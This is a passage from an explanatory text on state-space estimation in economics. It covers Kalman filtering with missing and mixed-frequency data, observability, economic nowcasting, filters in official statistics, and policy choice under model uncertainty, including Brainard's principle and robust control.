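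The new inflation figure is 2.0, with an error variance of 0.04. The variance of the surprise is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08, so the gain for the output gap is 0.16/0.08 = 2. The surprise of 0.2 raises the estimated gap from 0 to 0.4 and halves its variance from 0.64 to 0.32. Exact data would have raised the estimate to 0.8, but the filter raises it only half as far because the surprise could just as easily come from measurement error.

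### Missing readings and different frequencies

Suppose the statistical office cancels the next unemployment survey. The analyst predicts as usual but skips the other steps because, as the textbook section *Missing Values* explains, there is no new information. The estimate stays at 5.21 and its variance rises to 0.042, then to 0.052 if the office misses another month. After three missed surveys, the next reading gets a gain of 0.44, compared with 0.32 without the interruption.

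In this model the variance grows as long as the gap lasts. If unemployment instead kept 0.9 of its distance from a known normal level each month, the variance would never exceed 0.01/(1 − 0.81) = 0.053. *Reconstructing Missing Mandi Prices in North-East India with Regional Factors* (Deka, 2026) fills gaps in wholesale market records by combining models in which local price differences fade with models in which they persist.

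The gaps in such records can be informative. In the series that Deka selected from the state of Assam, 69.3 percent of the weekly prices are missing, and the reason may be a lapse in reporting, a closed market or a lack of trade. The basic filter assumes that the reason is unrelated to the price, which is probably false if floods closed the market. Deka tests the method by hiding known prices and estimating them, but points out that this test cannot show what prices would have been in weeks without trade.

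Estimates for a past month can also use data from later months, a method called smoothing. If exact unemployment figures exist for January and May but not for the months between, an estimate for March has a variance of 0.02 using the January figure alone and 0.01 using both. Policymakers in March had only the January figure, so a smoothed history overstates how precisely they could have known unemployment at the time.

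When only some statistics arrive, the analyst keeps only the rows of C that belong to them. The filter combines data of different frequencies in the same way. Li, Zhou and Pitt (2026), in *Dynamic Mortality Forecasting via Mixed-Frequency State-Space Models*, link monthly death counts to annual death rates through a hidden monthly index. The annual rate depends on the average of twelve monthly values, and the filter treats the rate as missing in every month except December. *Tracking the economy at high frequency* (2025) uses similar averages to connect monthly and quarterly series to hidden weekly values. The method also covers statistics that start late, such as state-level GDP in *Conditionally linear, matrix normal state space models* (2026), which is missing before 2006.

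A figure for a whole quarter also describes earlier months, so the state has to include unemployment in the current month and the two before it. Suppose the survey reading of 5.6 is for January and further surveys follow in February and March. In March, tax records also provide the average for the quarter, with an error variance of 0.01. This measurement adds the row (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to C and reduces the variance of the March estimate from 0.027 to 0.012. If the average is 0.1 below the filter's prediction, the March estimate falls by 0.07 and the January estimate by 0.06.

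This calculation assumes that errors in the tax records are unrelated to errors in the surveys. A quarterly average of the same three surveys would add no information, and an analyst who treated its errors as independent of the surveys' errors would count the same interviews twice.

### Two hidden parts of one statistic

Suppose y, the amount by which unemployment exceeds its normal level, is the sum of a, the part caused by weak demand, and b, the part caused by mismatched skills. If each part shrinks to 0.9 of its value each period, C is (1, 1) and CA is (0.9, 0.9), so the observability matrix O has rank 1. A total of 2 falls to 1.8 and then 1.62 whether it came entirely from weak demand or entirely from mismatched skills, so no record of y, however long, can separate the two parts.

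The filter still produces a split, but the split comes from the analyst's assumptions. If the analyst assumes that both parts receive shocks of equal variance, the filter eventually assigns half the total to each. If demand shocks are assumed to have three times the variance, it assigns three quarters to demand. Both splits fit the data equally well, although one might support a fiscal stimulus and the other retraining.

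If the skills part keeps only 0.5 of itself, CA is (0.9, 0.5) and O has rank 2. Two exact figures are then enough:

a(0) = [y(1) − 0.5y(0)]/0.4

A total of 2 followed by 1.4, for example, means that each part started at 1.

The system also passes the test with rates of 0.9 and 0.89, but the formula then divides by 0.01 instead of 0.4, which magnifies any error in the data. The table gives the typical error in the estimated starting value of a when each published figure has a typical error of 0.1 and no new shocks occur.

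| Persistence of the two parts | Typical error from two figures | Typical error from an endless record |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| 0.9 and 0.8 | 1.3 | 0.12 |
| 0.9 and 0.89 | 13 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 and 0.899 | 134 | 8.3 |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | no estimate possible | no estimate possible |

More data help only up to a point, because both parts fade and later figures contain less and less information about them. Kalman and Bucy show that observability is the condition for a matrix, known in statistics as the Fisher information matrix, to be invertible. The inverse of this matrix sets a lower limit on the variance of any unbiased estimate, one that is right on average. The endless-record errors in the table are at this limit, so no other unbiased method could reduce them.

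### What detectability guarantees

Real economies receive new shocks, so the estimate of the current split never becomes exact. Suppose the published total has no error and the shocks to each part have a variance of 0.01. The error variance for the demand part then settles at 0.009 when the two parts have persistence of 0.9 and 0.5, and at 0.026 when both have persistence of 0.9.

The second figure is finite even though the system is not observable. The difference between the two parts can't be learned from the data, but it fades by itself, and old errors fade with it, so the system is detectable. If both parts persisted in full, the variance would grow by 0.005 every period, even with perfect data on the total. Detectability keeps the error from growing forever but doesn't make it small, and here the error is still half of what it would be with no data.

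Kalman and Bucy proved that the error variance stays bounded if the system is observable or stable on its own. Later researchers replaced observability with a weaker condition, detectability. According to a theorem in *Error Analysis for the Linear Feedback Particle Filter* (2017), the variance converges exponentially fast to the same value from any starting point if the system is detectable and shocks reach every mode that does not die out.

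The filter's variance can settle while its estimate is still wrong. Suppose the normal unemployment rate is a constant 4 percent, and an analyst includes it in the state with a starting value of 5 and a variance of zero. The gain for that variable is then zero in every period, so the estimate stays at 5 and its variance stays at zero. Rawlings, Quah and Müller (2026), in *On asymptotic stability of the time-varying Kalman filter for unstabilizable linear systems*, prove that the effect of a wrong starting guess disappears if and only if the system is detectable and the starting variance is positive for every combination of variables that neither dies out nor receives shocks.

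Even with some initial doubt about a constant, the filter's gain for it shrinks towards zero as data accumulate. Rawlings and colleagues show that a disturbance that fades away can then still make the estimate diverge. It is safer to give the normal rate a small shock variance in the model, so that the rate can drift slightly and the filter keeps updating its estimate.

### Nonlinear models

The extended Kalman filter linearizes a nonlinear model around the latest estimate in each period. This works while the estimate is close to the truth but can fail badly near a tipping point. The ensemble Kalman filter instead runs many simulated copies of the system and calculates the gain from their spread. *Large-time behavior and accuracy of the Mean-Field Ensemble Kalman Filter* (2026) studies this filter's long-run accuracy.

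A single estimate with a variance can be misleading when the data fit two or more distinct values. If an index measures the square of an imbalance and reads 9, for example, the imbalance could be 3 or −3, and an estimate of 0 with a large variance describes neither. Particle filters can represent both possibilities because they keep many candidate states and weight each by how well it fits the data. They need far more computation than the Kalman filter, especially when the state has many variables.

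### Designing the estimate and the policy separately

Suppose unemployment is x points above target, and a policy of size u lowers it by u. The government's loss is (x − u)² + u², which counts both the remaining miss and the cost of acting. If the government knew x, it would choose u = x/2. If it has only an estimate x̂ with variance P, its expected loss is

(x̂ − u)² + u² + P

The last term does not contain u, so the best choice is u = x̂/2. With a target of 5.0 and an estimate of 5.21, u is about 0.11. Greater uncertainty, such as a variance of 3 instead of 0.03, would make the government worse off but would not change the best u.

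This is the simplest case of the separation principle, which covers problems with a linear model, a quadratic loss and Gaussian errors (linear-quadratic-Gaussian problems). One team can design the policy rule as if the state were known, while another designs the Kalman filter without knowing the policymaker's goals. Applying the rule to the filter's estimate then gives the best policy available from the data. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) also calls this substitution of the estimate for the true state "certainty equivalence". The control and estimation problems are duals in Kalman's sense, so the same type of equation yields both the policy rule and the filter's gain.

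The argument requires that P not depend on u. Georgiou and Lindquist (2011), in *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux*, show that many early proofs for continuous time assumed this without ruling out that a nonlinear policy rule might yield more information from the data. The assumption seems obvious because anyone who knows the inputs can subtract their effect from the data. The problem disappears if there is any delay between receiving data and acting on them, so it doesn't arise in the usual models that divide time into periods.

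According to *Mean Field approach to stochastic control with partial information* (2019), the principle works because the model is linear and the loss is quadratic, while assuming Gaussian errors only simplifies the filter. Georgiou and Lindquist extend the principle to shocks that arrive as sudden jumps.

Public policy violates the other assumptions. The effect of an instrument is rarely known, and when it is uncertain, using the instrument more strongly makes the outcome less predictable but may also produce data about the effect, as the subsidy with unknown responsiveness did. Limits on instruments break the principle too, because a central bank that cannot cut its rate much below zero may want to act before reaching that limit. Policy can also change the statistics. For example, a benefit for people who register as unemployed changes who registers, and therefore how the register relates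 to actual unemployment.

Losses are often far from quadratic. A hospital that expects to fill 90 of its 100 beds needs to know whether the typical error is 2 beds or 10, because running out is much worse than having beds to spare. A weaker form of separation still holds for such losses. In *Sensor Management in Multi-Stage Stochastic Control Problems with Imperfect State Information* (2025), the estimator gives the decision-maker the full probability distribution of the state instead of a single best estimate.

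According to the same work, whether separation applies depends mainly on the information pattern, meaning which data are available when someone makes a decision. The standard result assumes one decision-maker who remembers all past data. This assumption fails when a central bank and a finance ministry hold different data and act separately. Each can learn something from the other's decisions, so a change in the interest rate affects the economy and also gives the ministry information about what the bank has seen.

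## Filtering in economic nowcasts and official statistics

Central banks and finance ministries need to know how fast the economy is growing, but the first official US estimate of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces, normally appears about a month after the quarter ends. Until then they can use a nowcast, an estimate of the current quarter's growth from statistics that come out sooner, such as business surveys, job counts and retail sales. Many nowcasting models treat the condition of the economy as a hidden state and estimate it with the Kalman filter.

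### How a surprise moves the estimate

Economic statistics tend to rise and fall together, so a few hidden factors can summarize hundreds of them. Suppose there is one factor, f, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and GDP grows at 2 + 1.5f percent a year. After rescaling, a business survey and a job count each equal f plus an error, with an error variance of 1 for the survey and 0.5 for the job count. Before any data arrive, the estimate of f is 0 and the nowcast is 2 percent.

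The survey comes out first, at −1. The filter's gain is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, so the estimate of f falls to −0.5 and the nowcast to 1.25 percent. The model's forecast for the job count is now −0.5. The actual count is −0.2, which is weak by normal standards but above the forecast, so the nowcast rises to about 1.5 percent. Forecasters call the gap between a released figure and its forecast "news".

If the job count had come first, the final nowcast would have been the same, but the survey's gain would have been only 0.25. An early statistic can therefore move the nowcast more than a more accurate one that arrives later.

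In *Nowcasting*, Giannone, Reichlin and Small (2007) applied this method to about 200 monthly US series, which they summarized with two factors. Some series ran up to the current month while others stopped a month or two earlier, a pattern they called a "jagged edge". They treated each missing figure as a reading with infinite error variance, so the filter gave it no weight. They then used a regression to estimate GDP growth from the factors.

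Timing mattered as much as in the example. The release with the largest effect on accuracy included the Philadelphia Fed's business survey, which covers the month in which it appears. Industrial production measures output directly, but it came too late to add anything. The model did worse than a naive forecast of constant growth in the first month of a quarter and overtook it only after the employment report in the second month.

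At that point, its mean squared error for 1995 to 2004 was 9 percent lower than the naive forecast's, and the professional forecasters' was 6 percent lower. Both gains are small, since cutting squared error by 9 percent cuts the typical error by only about 5 percent. For later quarters, neither the model nor the professionals beat the naive forecast. The comparison favours the model a little, because Giannone and colleagues used data as they stood in March 2005, including revisions that forecasters could not have seen at the time.

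Siliverstovs (2021) found a reason for such modest averages in a later model from the New York Fed. During expansions, the model's nowcasts were at best as accurate as assuming that growth would equal its historical mean, but during recessions they cut the mean squared error by about 90 percent. Nowcasts are therefore most useful during recessions, and their average accuracy depends heavily on how many recessions the test period includes.

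### The New York Fed's model and the pandemic

The New York Fed began publishing its Staff Nowcast in April 2016 and suspended it in September 2021, because the pandemic had made the data too erratic for the model. It relaunched the nowcast two years later with a new design (New York Fed, 2023). *The New York Fed Staff Nowcast 2.0* (Almuzara, Baker and colleagues, 2023) describes the new model, which uses 35 data series, a slowly changing growth trend and five factors. One factor affects every series, and the others affect groups such as surveys or labour data.

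The most important change is that the new model lets variances drift over time and can scale up a single shock two to five times. A filter with fixed variances applies the same gain to a huge surprise as to an ordinary one, so in the one-factor example, a survey reading of −10 would lower the estimate of f by 5. If the new model estimates that the survey's error was five times its normal size, the error variance becomes 25, the gain falls to 0.04, and the same reading lowers the estimate by only 0.4. If it instead estimates that the factor received a shock five times the normal size, the gain is 0.96 and the estimate falls by 9.6.

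A single reading can't show how much of a movement comes from the common factor. If related series also differ from their forecasts, the model attributes more of the movement to that factor.

Almuzara and colleagues reran the new model on the data available week by week in 2020. The growth estimate for the second quarter fell from 1.4 percent to −16.4 percent by mid-April, as manufacturing surveys came in. In early May, the April employment figures lowered it to −143.1 percent, which is impossible even as an annual rate because output can't fall by more than 100 percent. The final estimate was about −36 percent, and the first official figure was −32.9 percent.

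The paper concludes that the model processed the extreme data effectively, which seems generous. After the April re-estimation, the band meant to contain the outcome with 68 percent probability was only 6.5 points wide, but the estimate then moved by more than 120 points. By the end of the quarter the band was 2.8 points wide, and the official figure fell outside it. The model was also designed with hindsight, since one of its five factors exists only from March to September 2020.

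Its later record is no better. The table gives the mean squared error against the first official GDP figure.

| When the model made the estimate | 2006 to 2019 | Late 2020 to early 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Two months before the GDP release | 2.2 | 8.0 |
| One month before | 1.5 | 6.5 |
| One day before | 1.3 | 7.7 |

Before the pandemic, the model became more accurate as data arrived, and its final error was slightly below the old model's 1.5. Afterwards, the last month of data made it less accurate. Guessing 2 percent growth every quarter from late 2020 to early 2023 would have given a mean squared error of 9.0, not much above the model's 7.7. But ten quarters are a small sample, and about two fifths of the model's total squared error comes from a single quarter in early 2022, when it estimated growth of 4.1 percent and the first official figure was −1.4.

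### Factor models, accounting and professional forecasters

Professional forecasters had trouble in the same period. According to the Atlanta Fed (2022), its GDPNow model and the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economists both missed by about 0.5 percentage points on average in the five and a half years before the pandemic. From the start of the pandemic until early 2022, GDPNow missed by 1.9 points on average and the economists by 1.7.

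*GDPNow* (2026) reports that the Atlanta Fed model's final estimates missed by an average of 0.77 points from 2011 to mid-2025, and the bank sees no compelling evidence that they are more accurate than professional forecasts. This record supports a weaker claim than the one New York Fed economists had made earlier, that nowcasting models do at least as well as institutional and private forecasters. Models have other advantages, such as updating every few days and showing exactly which figure changed the estimate.

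Unlike a pure factor model, GDPNow forecasts 13 components of GDP, such as consumer spending and exports, and adds them up roughly as the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis does. A factor is only one of its inputs, used to predict monthly figures that have not yet come out.

The same figure can move the two approaches' estimates in opposite directions. Imports usually rise when the economy is doing well, so a factor model may raise its estimate when imports surge. The national accounts, however, subtract imports because they are part of spending but not of domestic production. *Forecasting Challenges in Turbulent Times* (Higgins, 2025) shows a case from September 2025 in which strong import figures slightly raised the New York Fed's nowcast but lowered GDPNow's estimate of the contribution from trade.

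This disagreement was much larger in early 2025, when companies stocked up before new tariffs took effect. *Component-Based Dynamic Factor Nowcast Model* (O'Keeffe and Petrova, 2025) combined the approaches by using factors to estimate six components and then adding them up. Its results for the first quarter of 2025 differed sharply from the Staff Nowcast.

| First quarter of 2025 | Annual growth rate (percent) |
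|---|---|
| Staff Nowcast, 18 April | 2.58 |
| Component-based model, 18 April | −3.16 |
| Component-based model, if all surprise imports went into stocks | −0.79 |
| Official GDP figure as of September 2025 | −0.6 |
| Official figure for private domestic demand | 1.9 |

The third estimate was closest, but it relied on an assumption about warehouses, for which there was no data yet. The Staff Nowcast was also less wrong than it looks, because its factors track what many series have in common, and by that measure the economy was growing. The last row, which excludes trade, inventories and government spending, also shows growth.

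Over the 75 quarters from 2006 to 2024, excluding three extreme ones, the component-based model's typical error was about 15 percent lower than that of the Staff Nowcast, which tended to overestimate growth. O'Keeffe and Petrova also found that, just before the GDP release, the Blue Chip survey of forecasters was closer to the latest revised figure than the first official estimate was. Official GDP is itself measured with error. For the last quarter of 2008, the first official figure was −3.8 percent, 1.2 points below the reconstructed nowcast of −2.6 percent, and two months of revisions lowered it by a further 2.5 points.

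### Filters inside official statistics

Since 2010, Statistics Netherlands has used a filter to produce its official monthly labour force figures, whereas statistical offices usually calculate unemployment from the current sample alone. Jan van den Brakel and Sabine Krieg developed the underlying structural time-series model, which splits a series into parts such as a trend and a seasonal pattern and lets each part change gradually.

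Using earlier months' samples makes the estimates more precise, and the gain can be large when monthly samples are small. In the earlier unemployment filter example, each survey had a typical error of 0.3 points, while the filtered estimate's error settled at about 0.16 points. The office would need more than three times as many interviews to get the same precision from one month's survey.

Dutch households answer the survey five times at intervals of three months, so each month's data come from five groups, one for each interview. Measured unemployment tends to be lower in the later interviews than in the first. If every interview had its own unknown bias, adding a point to the true rate and subtracting it from each bias would leave the data unchanged, so no amount of data could determine the rate. Van den Brakel and Krieg solve this by assuming that the first interview is correct. The filter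 can then estimate the other biases, but any error in the first interview carries over into the official figure.

A redesigned questionnaire creates a similar problem. The Dutch model includes a step change for each redesign, so that a new way of asking about work does not show up as a change in unemployment. Suppose measured unemployment jumps by 0.8 points in the month of the switch. If unemployment normally changes slowly, the filter will attribute most of the jump to the questionnaire, which is wrong if a recession started that month. Running the old and new surveys side by side avoids this, but costs more. This was not possible in March 2020, because the lockdown stopped face-to-face interviews just as the labour market changed.

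The US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses the same family of models to estimate unemployment in individual states, where the monthly samples are too small to be reliable on their own.

### Output gaps and natural interest rates

Forecasters can eventually check their estimates of GDP and unemployment against official figures, but they can't do this for the output gap, because official statistics report only total output, which is the sum of a trend and the gap. If output falls 2 percent below its old path, the gap may be −2 percent, or the trend may have fallen by 2 percent and the gap may be zero. Later data help to separate the two cases, since a temporary slump fades and a lower trend persists, but a central bank has to set interest rates before those data exist.

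In 2002, Athanasios Orphanides and Simon van Norden used several common methods to compare estimates of the US output gap made with the data available at the time against estimates made years later. The revisions were about as large as the gap itself and lasted a long time, and the early estimates were especially poor around turning points. Most of the revisions came from the difficulty of estimating the trend at the end of a series, which better data collection can't fix, rather than from corrections to the GDP data.

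The natural rate of interest, the neutral rate after inflation, is inferred even less directly from data. In 2003, Thomas Laubach and John Williams estimated it with a filter in which the rate drifts over time. In their model, when actual rates are below the natural rate, output rises relative to trend, which then raises inflation.

The toy economy shows why the estimates are imprecise. If the natural rate is a point higher than the bank thinks, the next period's output gap is 0.5 higher than expected, and inflation one period later is 0.1 higher. Inferring the natural rate from inflation therefore multiplies any error in inflation by 10, even if everything else is known exactly. If raising the interest rate by a point lowered output by only 0.1, the factor would be 50.

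Laubach and Williams called their estimates very imprecise. Standard errors for models of this type usually exceed one percentage point, so a 95 percent band is usually at least about four points wide. For a central estimate of 1 percent, the band would run from about −1 to 3 percent. A central bank with its real rate at 2 percent could not tell from this whether it was restraining or stimulating the economy. The New York Fed (2026) reported in June that its projections of the short-run natural rate had risen slightly since March. Those projections come from a different, more detailed model, but a slight change in a quantity this uncertain is weak evidence that the rate itself has changed.

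### The US data gap of autumn 2025

The US government shutdown that began on 1 October 2025 lasted 43 days and interrupted the collection of official data. *Phantom Figures* (O'Trakoun, 2025) explains that some of the missing data were only late, while others will never exist. The Bureau of Labor Statistics cancelled the October consumer price index (CPI) and did not carry out that month's household survey, which is used to calculate the unemployment rate. People can't reliably recall months later whether they were looking for work in a particular week.

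The November price index appeared on 18 December without a monthly inflation rate for October or November. The September and November levels show the total change over the two months but not how it was divided between them. If prices rose 0.4 percent in total, the monthly rates could have been 0.2 and 0.2 or 0.5 and −0.1. The Cleveland Fed's *Inflation Nowcasting Model Methodological Approach to Missing October and November 2025 CPI* (2025) describes how the bank filled in October with an estimate from its own inflation model.

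Filling in a missing release with the model's own estimate keeps the model running but adds no information. A filter that treated the estimate as a real reading would understate its error. When a reading is missing, a Kalman filter instead skips the update and lets the variance grow. Forecasters at the bank RBC similarly signaled greater uncertainty when releases were missing. They kept publishing forecasts for those releases but called them "lower conviction" because they rested on assumed figures for earlier months.

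Others looked for substitutes, and regional business surveys, which continued during the shutdown, got more attention than usual, according to CFO Dive. Private data can also help. *Nowcasting GDP Growth for Kenya* (Danov, Giannone and colleagues, 2026) adds digital transactions to official monthly indicators in a factor model. But estimating how payments relate to growth requires official GDP figures, so private data can replace official statistics more easily for a few months than permanently.

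The Bureau of Economic Analysis also delayed its first estimate of third-quarter GDP, cancelling the 30 October release and publishing just before Christmas. On 31 October, the New York Fed's nowcast was 2.35 percent, with a 50 percent chance that growth would be between 1.32 and 3.41 percent (Fox Business, *Government shutdown blocks key GDP data release*). GDPNow stood at 4.2 percent on 21 November (investingLive, 2025). The official figure was 4.3 percent (4lights, *GDP Nowcast*).

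The New York Fed's miss proves little, since a 50 percent probability band should miss half the time. GDPNow's success is also weak evidence that nowcasts can do without official data, because the quarter had ended before the shutdown began and the model had already reached 3.8 percent by early October. The data gap was more serious for the fourth quarter. *When the Government Shuts Down, the Data Goes Dark* reports that the private model behind 4lights, which normally uses about 240 data points a quarter, was missing roughly 27 percent of them.

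### When fewer people answer

Britain's Labour Force Survey deteriorated more slowly. In the third quarter of 2023, about 17 percent of sampled households took part, down from nearly 50 percent ten years earlier. The Office for National Statistics suspended the survey's main estimates that October. As a stopgap, it updated earlier survey figures using payroll tax records for employment and the number of people claiming unemployment-related benefits for unemployment. The office resumed publishing the survey's estimates in February 2024 with a warning about their quality, while it enlarged the sample, brought back face-to-face interviews and worked on a replacement survey.

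A smaller sample increases random error. If a survey approaches the same number of households, a fall in its response rate from 50 to 17 percent raises the typical error by about 70 percent. A filter can allow for this by giving each survey less weight.

Filtering can't correct for differences between people who answer a survey and those who don't. Suppose unemployment is 4 percent among people who respond and 6 percent among those who don't. The survey shows 4 percent at any response rate, but the true rate is 5 percent if half respond and 5.7 percent if 17 percent do. Statistical offices reduce such errors by giving more weight to underrepresented groups, such as young men, but this works only if the young men who answer resemble those who don't.

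If the survey's bias is steady, analysts can't detect it from the survey alone, because a constant error looks the same as a different level of unemployment. They can check the survey against tax and benefit records, but payroll records leave out the self-employed, and many people looking for work don't claim benefits. When the survey and the records diverge, analysts still have to decide how much of the difference is bias and how much is a change in who is self-employed or who claims benefits.

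## Choosing policy when the model may be wrong

Besides estimating hidden conditions, a policymaker needs a model of how policy will change them, and the model's coefficients are estimates too. In the toy economy, the interest rate affects inflation only because a fifth of any output gap feeds into the next period's inflation. If the true share were zero, the central bank would have no influence over inflation, even though its model passed the rank test.

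With a smaller error, the bank still has control, but its planned rates miss the target. To bring both the output gap and inflation from 0 to 1 in two periods, it sets the rate at −10 and then +6. If the true share is 0.1 rather than the assumed 0.2, inflation ends at 0.5 instead of 1.

### How far is the model from an uncontrollable one?

Almost any small change makes an uncontrollable system pass the rank test, so it is more useful to ask how much a controllable system would have to change to fail it. Noferini and Poloni (2026), in *Matrix Nearness Problems Revisited*, define the distance to uncontrollability as the size of the smallest change in A and B that makes the system uncontrollable. Here "size" can mean the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the coefficients. In 1984 Eising proved that

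distance = the minimum, over all complex numbers s, of σ([A − sI, B])

where [A − sI, B] is A − sI with B placed beside it, and σ is the smallest singular value. The smallest singular value of a matrix is the size of the smallest change that lowers its rank.

The formula follows from the mode test. If a nonzero row q satisfies qA = sq and qB = 0, then q[A − sI, B] = 0, so [A − sI, B] has rank below n. For a given s, the smallest change that lowers the rank in this way has size σ, so the last step is to find the s that makes σ smallest.

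For the toy economy, the matrix has the rows (0.8 − s, 0, −0.5) and (0.2, 0.9 − s, 0). Its smallest singular value is lowest at s = 0.92, where it is 0.195. Deleting the link from output to inflation is a change of 0.2, only slightly larger than the smallest change that would make the bank lose control. That smallest change cuts the link to about 0.015 and lets a higher interest rate raise inflation directly, with a coefficient of 0.05, as might happen if firms passed on their borrowing costs. The combination p + 0.11g then shrinks to 0.92 times its previous value each period, whatever the bank does.

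The distance also shows how narrowly a system passes the controllability test. For two regions with persistence of 0.8 and 0.7 under one central bank, it is 0.05, half the difference between the two rates. If the rates are 0.8 and 0.7999, it is only 0.00005. The distance can be smaller in larger models. *Linear Systems can be Hard to Learn* (2021) shows that in a standard chain of variables, where each accumulates the one before it, the distance falls roughly in inverse proportion to the length of the chain.

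If the combined error in A and B is smaller than the distance, the true system is controllable too. But the distance depends on the units. If we measure the output gap in tenths of a percent, the link to inflation becomes 0.02 and the distance is at most 0.02, although the economy is the same. It is safer to compare the important coefficients with their standard errors. If the 0.2 has a standard error of 0.1, the data barely rule out an economy in which the bank cannot influence inflation.

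### Brainard's case for doing less

In 1967 the economist William Brainard asked how strongly to use an instrument whose effect is uncertain. Suppose a policymaker wants to change a target by z, and each unit of the instrument u changes it by an amount with mean k and variance v. The expected squared miss is

(z − ku)² + vu²

The first term is the average miss, squared, and the second is the unpredictability that the policy itself adds. The best setting is

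u = kz/(k² + v)

With k = 1 and v = 0.25, this is 0.8z. The policymaker deliberately falls short by a fifth on average, which gives an expected loss of 0.20z², compared with 0.25z² when aiming for the full change. Barlevy (2010), in *Robustness and Macroeconomic Policy*, points out that uncertainty about other influences on the target is no reason to fall short, because it adds the same amount to the loss whatever the policy.

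Central bankers took up the idea. *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999) quotes Alan Blinder's 1995 advice to work out the right response as if there were no uncertainty "and then do less". The Bank of England's *Monetary policy and uncertainty* describes staff research on whether this kind of uncertainty could mean slower, smoother changes in interest rates.

A policymaker who does less because the model is uncertain can still act before there is proof that the instrument works. Suppose one model implies an effect of 1, another implies no effect, and both are equally likely. Then k = 0.5 and v = 0.25, and the formula gives u = z, the full setting for the first model. If the second model is right, the action is wasted but does no harm. The formula recommends this action even though an effect of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.5 would be statistically insignificant. Brock,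 Durlauf and West (2003), who extend Brainard's framework to wider uncertainty about models, criticize the practice of judging a policy by the statistical significance of a coefficient and instead compare the losses that different policies would lead to.

Caution can also backfire when people anticipate it. Dupraz, Guilloux-Nefussi and Penalver (2019), in *A Pitfall of Cautiousness in Monetary Policy*, argue that Brainard's principle is wise in general but gives a central bank a "cautiousness bias". As a simple illustration, suppose half of expected inflation feeds into actual inflation, and people know that the bank will offset only 80 percent of any inflationary pressure. They expect some inflation to remain, and that expectation adds to the pressure. With k = 1 and v = 0.25, a bank that could commit in advance would do best to offset 89 percent.

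### Why counting instruments is no longer enough

When the effects of the policy instruments are uncertain, the settings that solve Tinbergen's equations hit the targets only on average and may be far from the best settings.

When two instruments have nearly proportional effects on employment and inflation, such as (2, 1) and (4, 2.1), raising employment by 3 without changing inflation takes 31.5 units of the first and −15 of the second. If each of the four effects has an independent typical error of 0.1, the resulting changes in employment and inflation each have a typical error of 3.5, which is more than the increase in employment the government wants. A sensible government would therefore not use the instruments this way, even though it has enough of them to control both outcomes.

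Counting instruments against targets can also make a useful instrument look redundant. With one target and one instrument, the expected loss was 0.20z². If a second instrument has the same mean and variance, and its error is unrelated to the first's, the best policy is to set each at 0.44z, which reduces the expected loss to 0.11z². Using both helps because unrelated errors tend to partly cancel, as they do when an investor holds shares in several companies.

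### When uncertainty calls for a stronger response

Uncertainty about how long a problem will last can work the other way. In an example of Barlevy's, a policymaker must act before seeing the latest shock, and shocks partly carry over from one period to the next. Suppose the policymaker is a central bank, the shocks are inflationary pressures, and the carry-over rate ρ is between 0.5 and 0.9. The bank follows a fixed rule that offsets a fraction a of last period's pressure. If it knew ρ was 0.7, it would choose a = 0.7.

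Without that knowledge, 0.7 is too low. The avoidable part of the loss is proportional to

(ρ − a)²/(1 − ρ²)

because persistent pressures build up to larger sizes. With a = 0.7, this is 0.21 if ρ is 0.9 but only 0.05 if ρ is 0.5. A bank that wants to make the worse of the two outcomes as mild as possible chooses a = 0.77. One that thinks the two extremes equally likely and minimizes its average loss goes further, to 0.82. The stronger response therefore comes from the lopsided costs of the two mistakes and does not depend on pessimism.

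When policy has two targets, it may be unclear which response is stronger. Barlevy also considers a central bank that does not know how much output it must give up to lower inflation. If it prepares for the worst case, in which inflation barely responds to output, it tries harder to stabilize output and tolerates larger swings in inflation.

### Planning for the worst nearby model

Brainard assumes that the policymaker knows the probabilities of a policy's possible effects, which is a strong assumption when people disagree about how the economy works. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent adapted robust control, an engineering method that doesn't require these probabilities. Their policymaker has one reference model, suspects that it is slightly wrong, and chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across errors of a plausible size.

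The reference model gets an extra term w:

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + w(t)

The policymaker chooses u to minimize, and an imaginary opponent chooses w to maximize, the discounted sum over all periods of

loss − θw²

The opponent can make w depend on the state, so w can represent wrong coefficients as well as bad luck. For example, w = 0.05x has the same effect as persistence 0.05 higher than the model assumes. The penalty θ limits how large an error the opponent will choose. If θ is very large, w is close to zero and the result is ordinary optimal control. Lowering θ means preparing for larger errors.

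*Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2004) limits the size of the model's errors using relative entropy, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. When shocks are normally distributed, shifting their mean by w produces a relative entropy proportional to w², which is why the penalty is on w².

The mechanism is easiest to see in the earlier one-period problem, where unemployment is x points above target, the loss from a policy of size u is (x − u)² + u², and the best choice is u = x/2. If the government fears that unemployment will be w higher than the model predicts, it has to minimize over u the maximum over w of

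(x − u + w)² + u² − θw²

For θ above 1, the most damaging error is w = (x − u)/(θ − 1), and the best policy is u = θx/(2θ − 1). With θ = 2, the government offsets two thirds of the problem instead of half, because the worst error grows with the part it leaves alone. If θ is below 1, the penalty is too weak to limit the opponent's error, and the worst-case loss is infinite whatever the government does.

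### How large an error to fear

The number θ has no obvious meaning to a policymaker, so Hansen and Sargent translate it into a detection-error probability, the chance that a statistician with a given amount of data would pick the wrong model when trying to tell the reference model from the worst-case model. In *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics*, they recommend using these probabilities to keep the degree of robustness empirically plausible, since an error that past data would easily have exposed is not worth guarding against.

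Suppose unemployment would be 1 point above target in every quarter without policy, and ordinary shocks have a typical size of 1 point. The table shows what each penalty implies with 40 quarters of data.

| Penalty θ | Share of the problem offset | Feared error w (points) | Chance of picking the wrong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 0.50 | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 26% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 15% |
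| 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 6% |

In the first row the two models are identical, so the statistician can only guess. A government that wanted to guard against errors with at least a 10 percent chance of escaping notice could use a penalty of 2 but not 1.5. With 80 quarters of data, the chance of an error escaping notice at a penalty of 2 falls to 7 percent, so the government would have to raise the penalty and respond less strongly.

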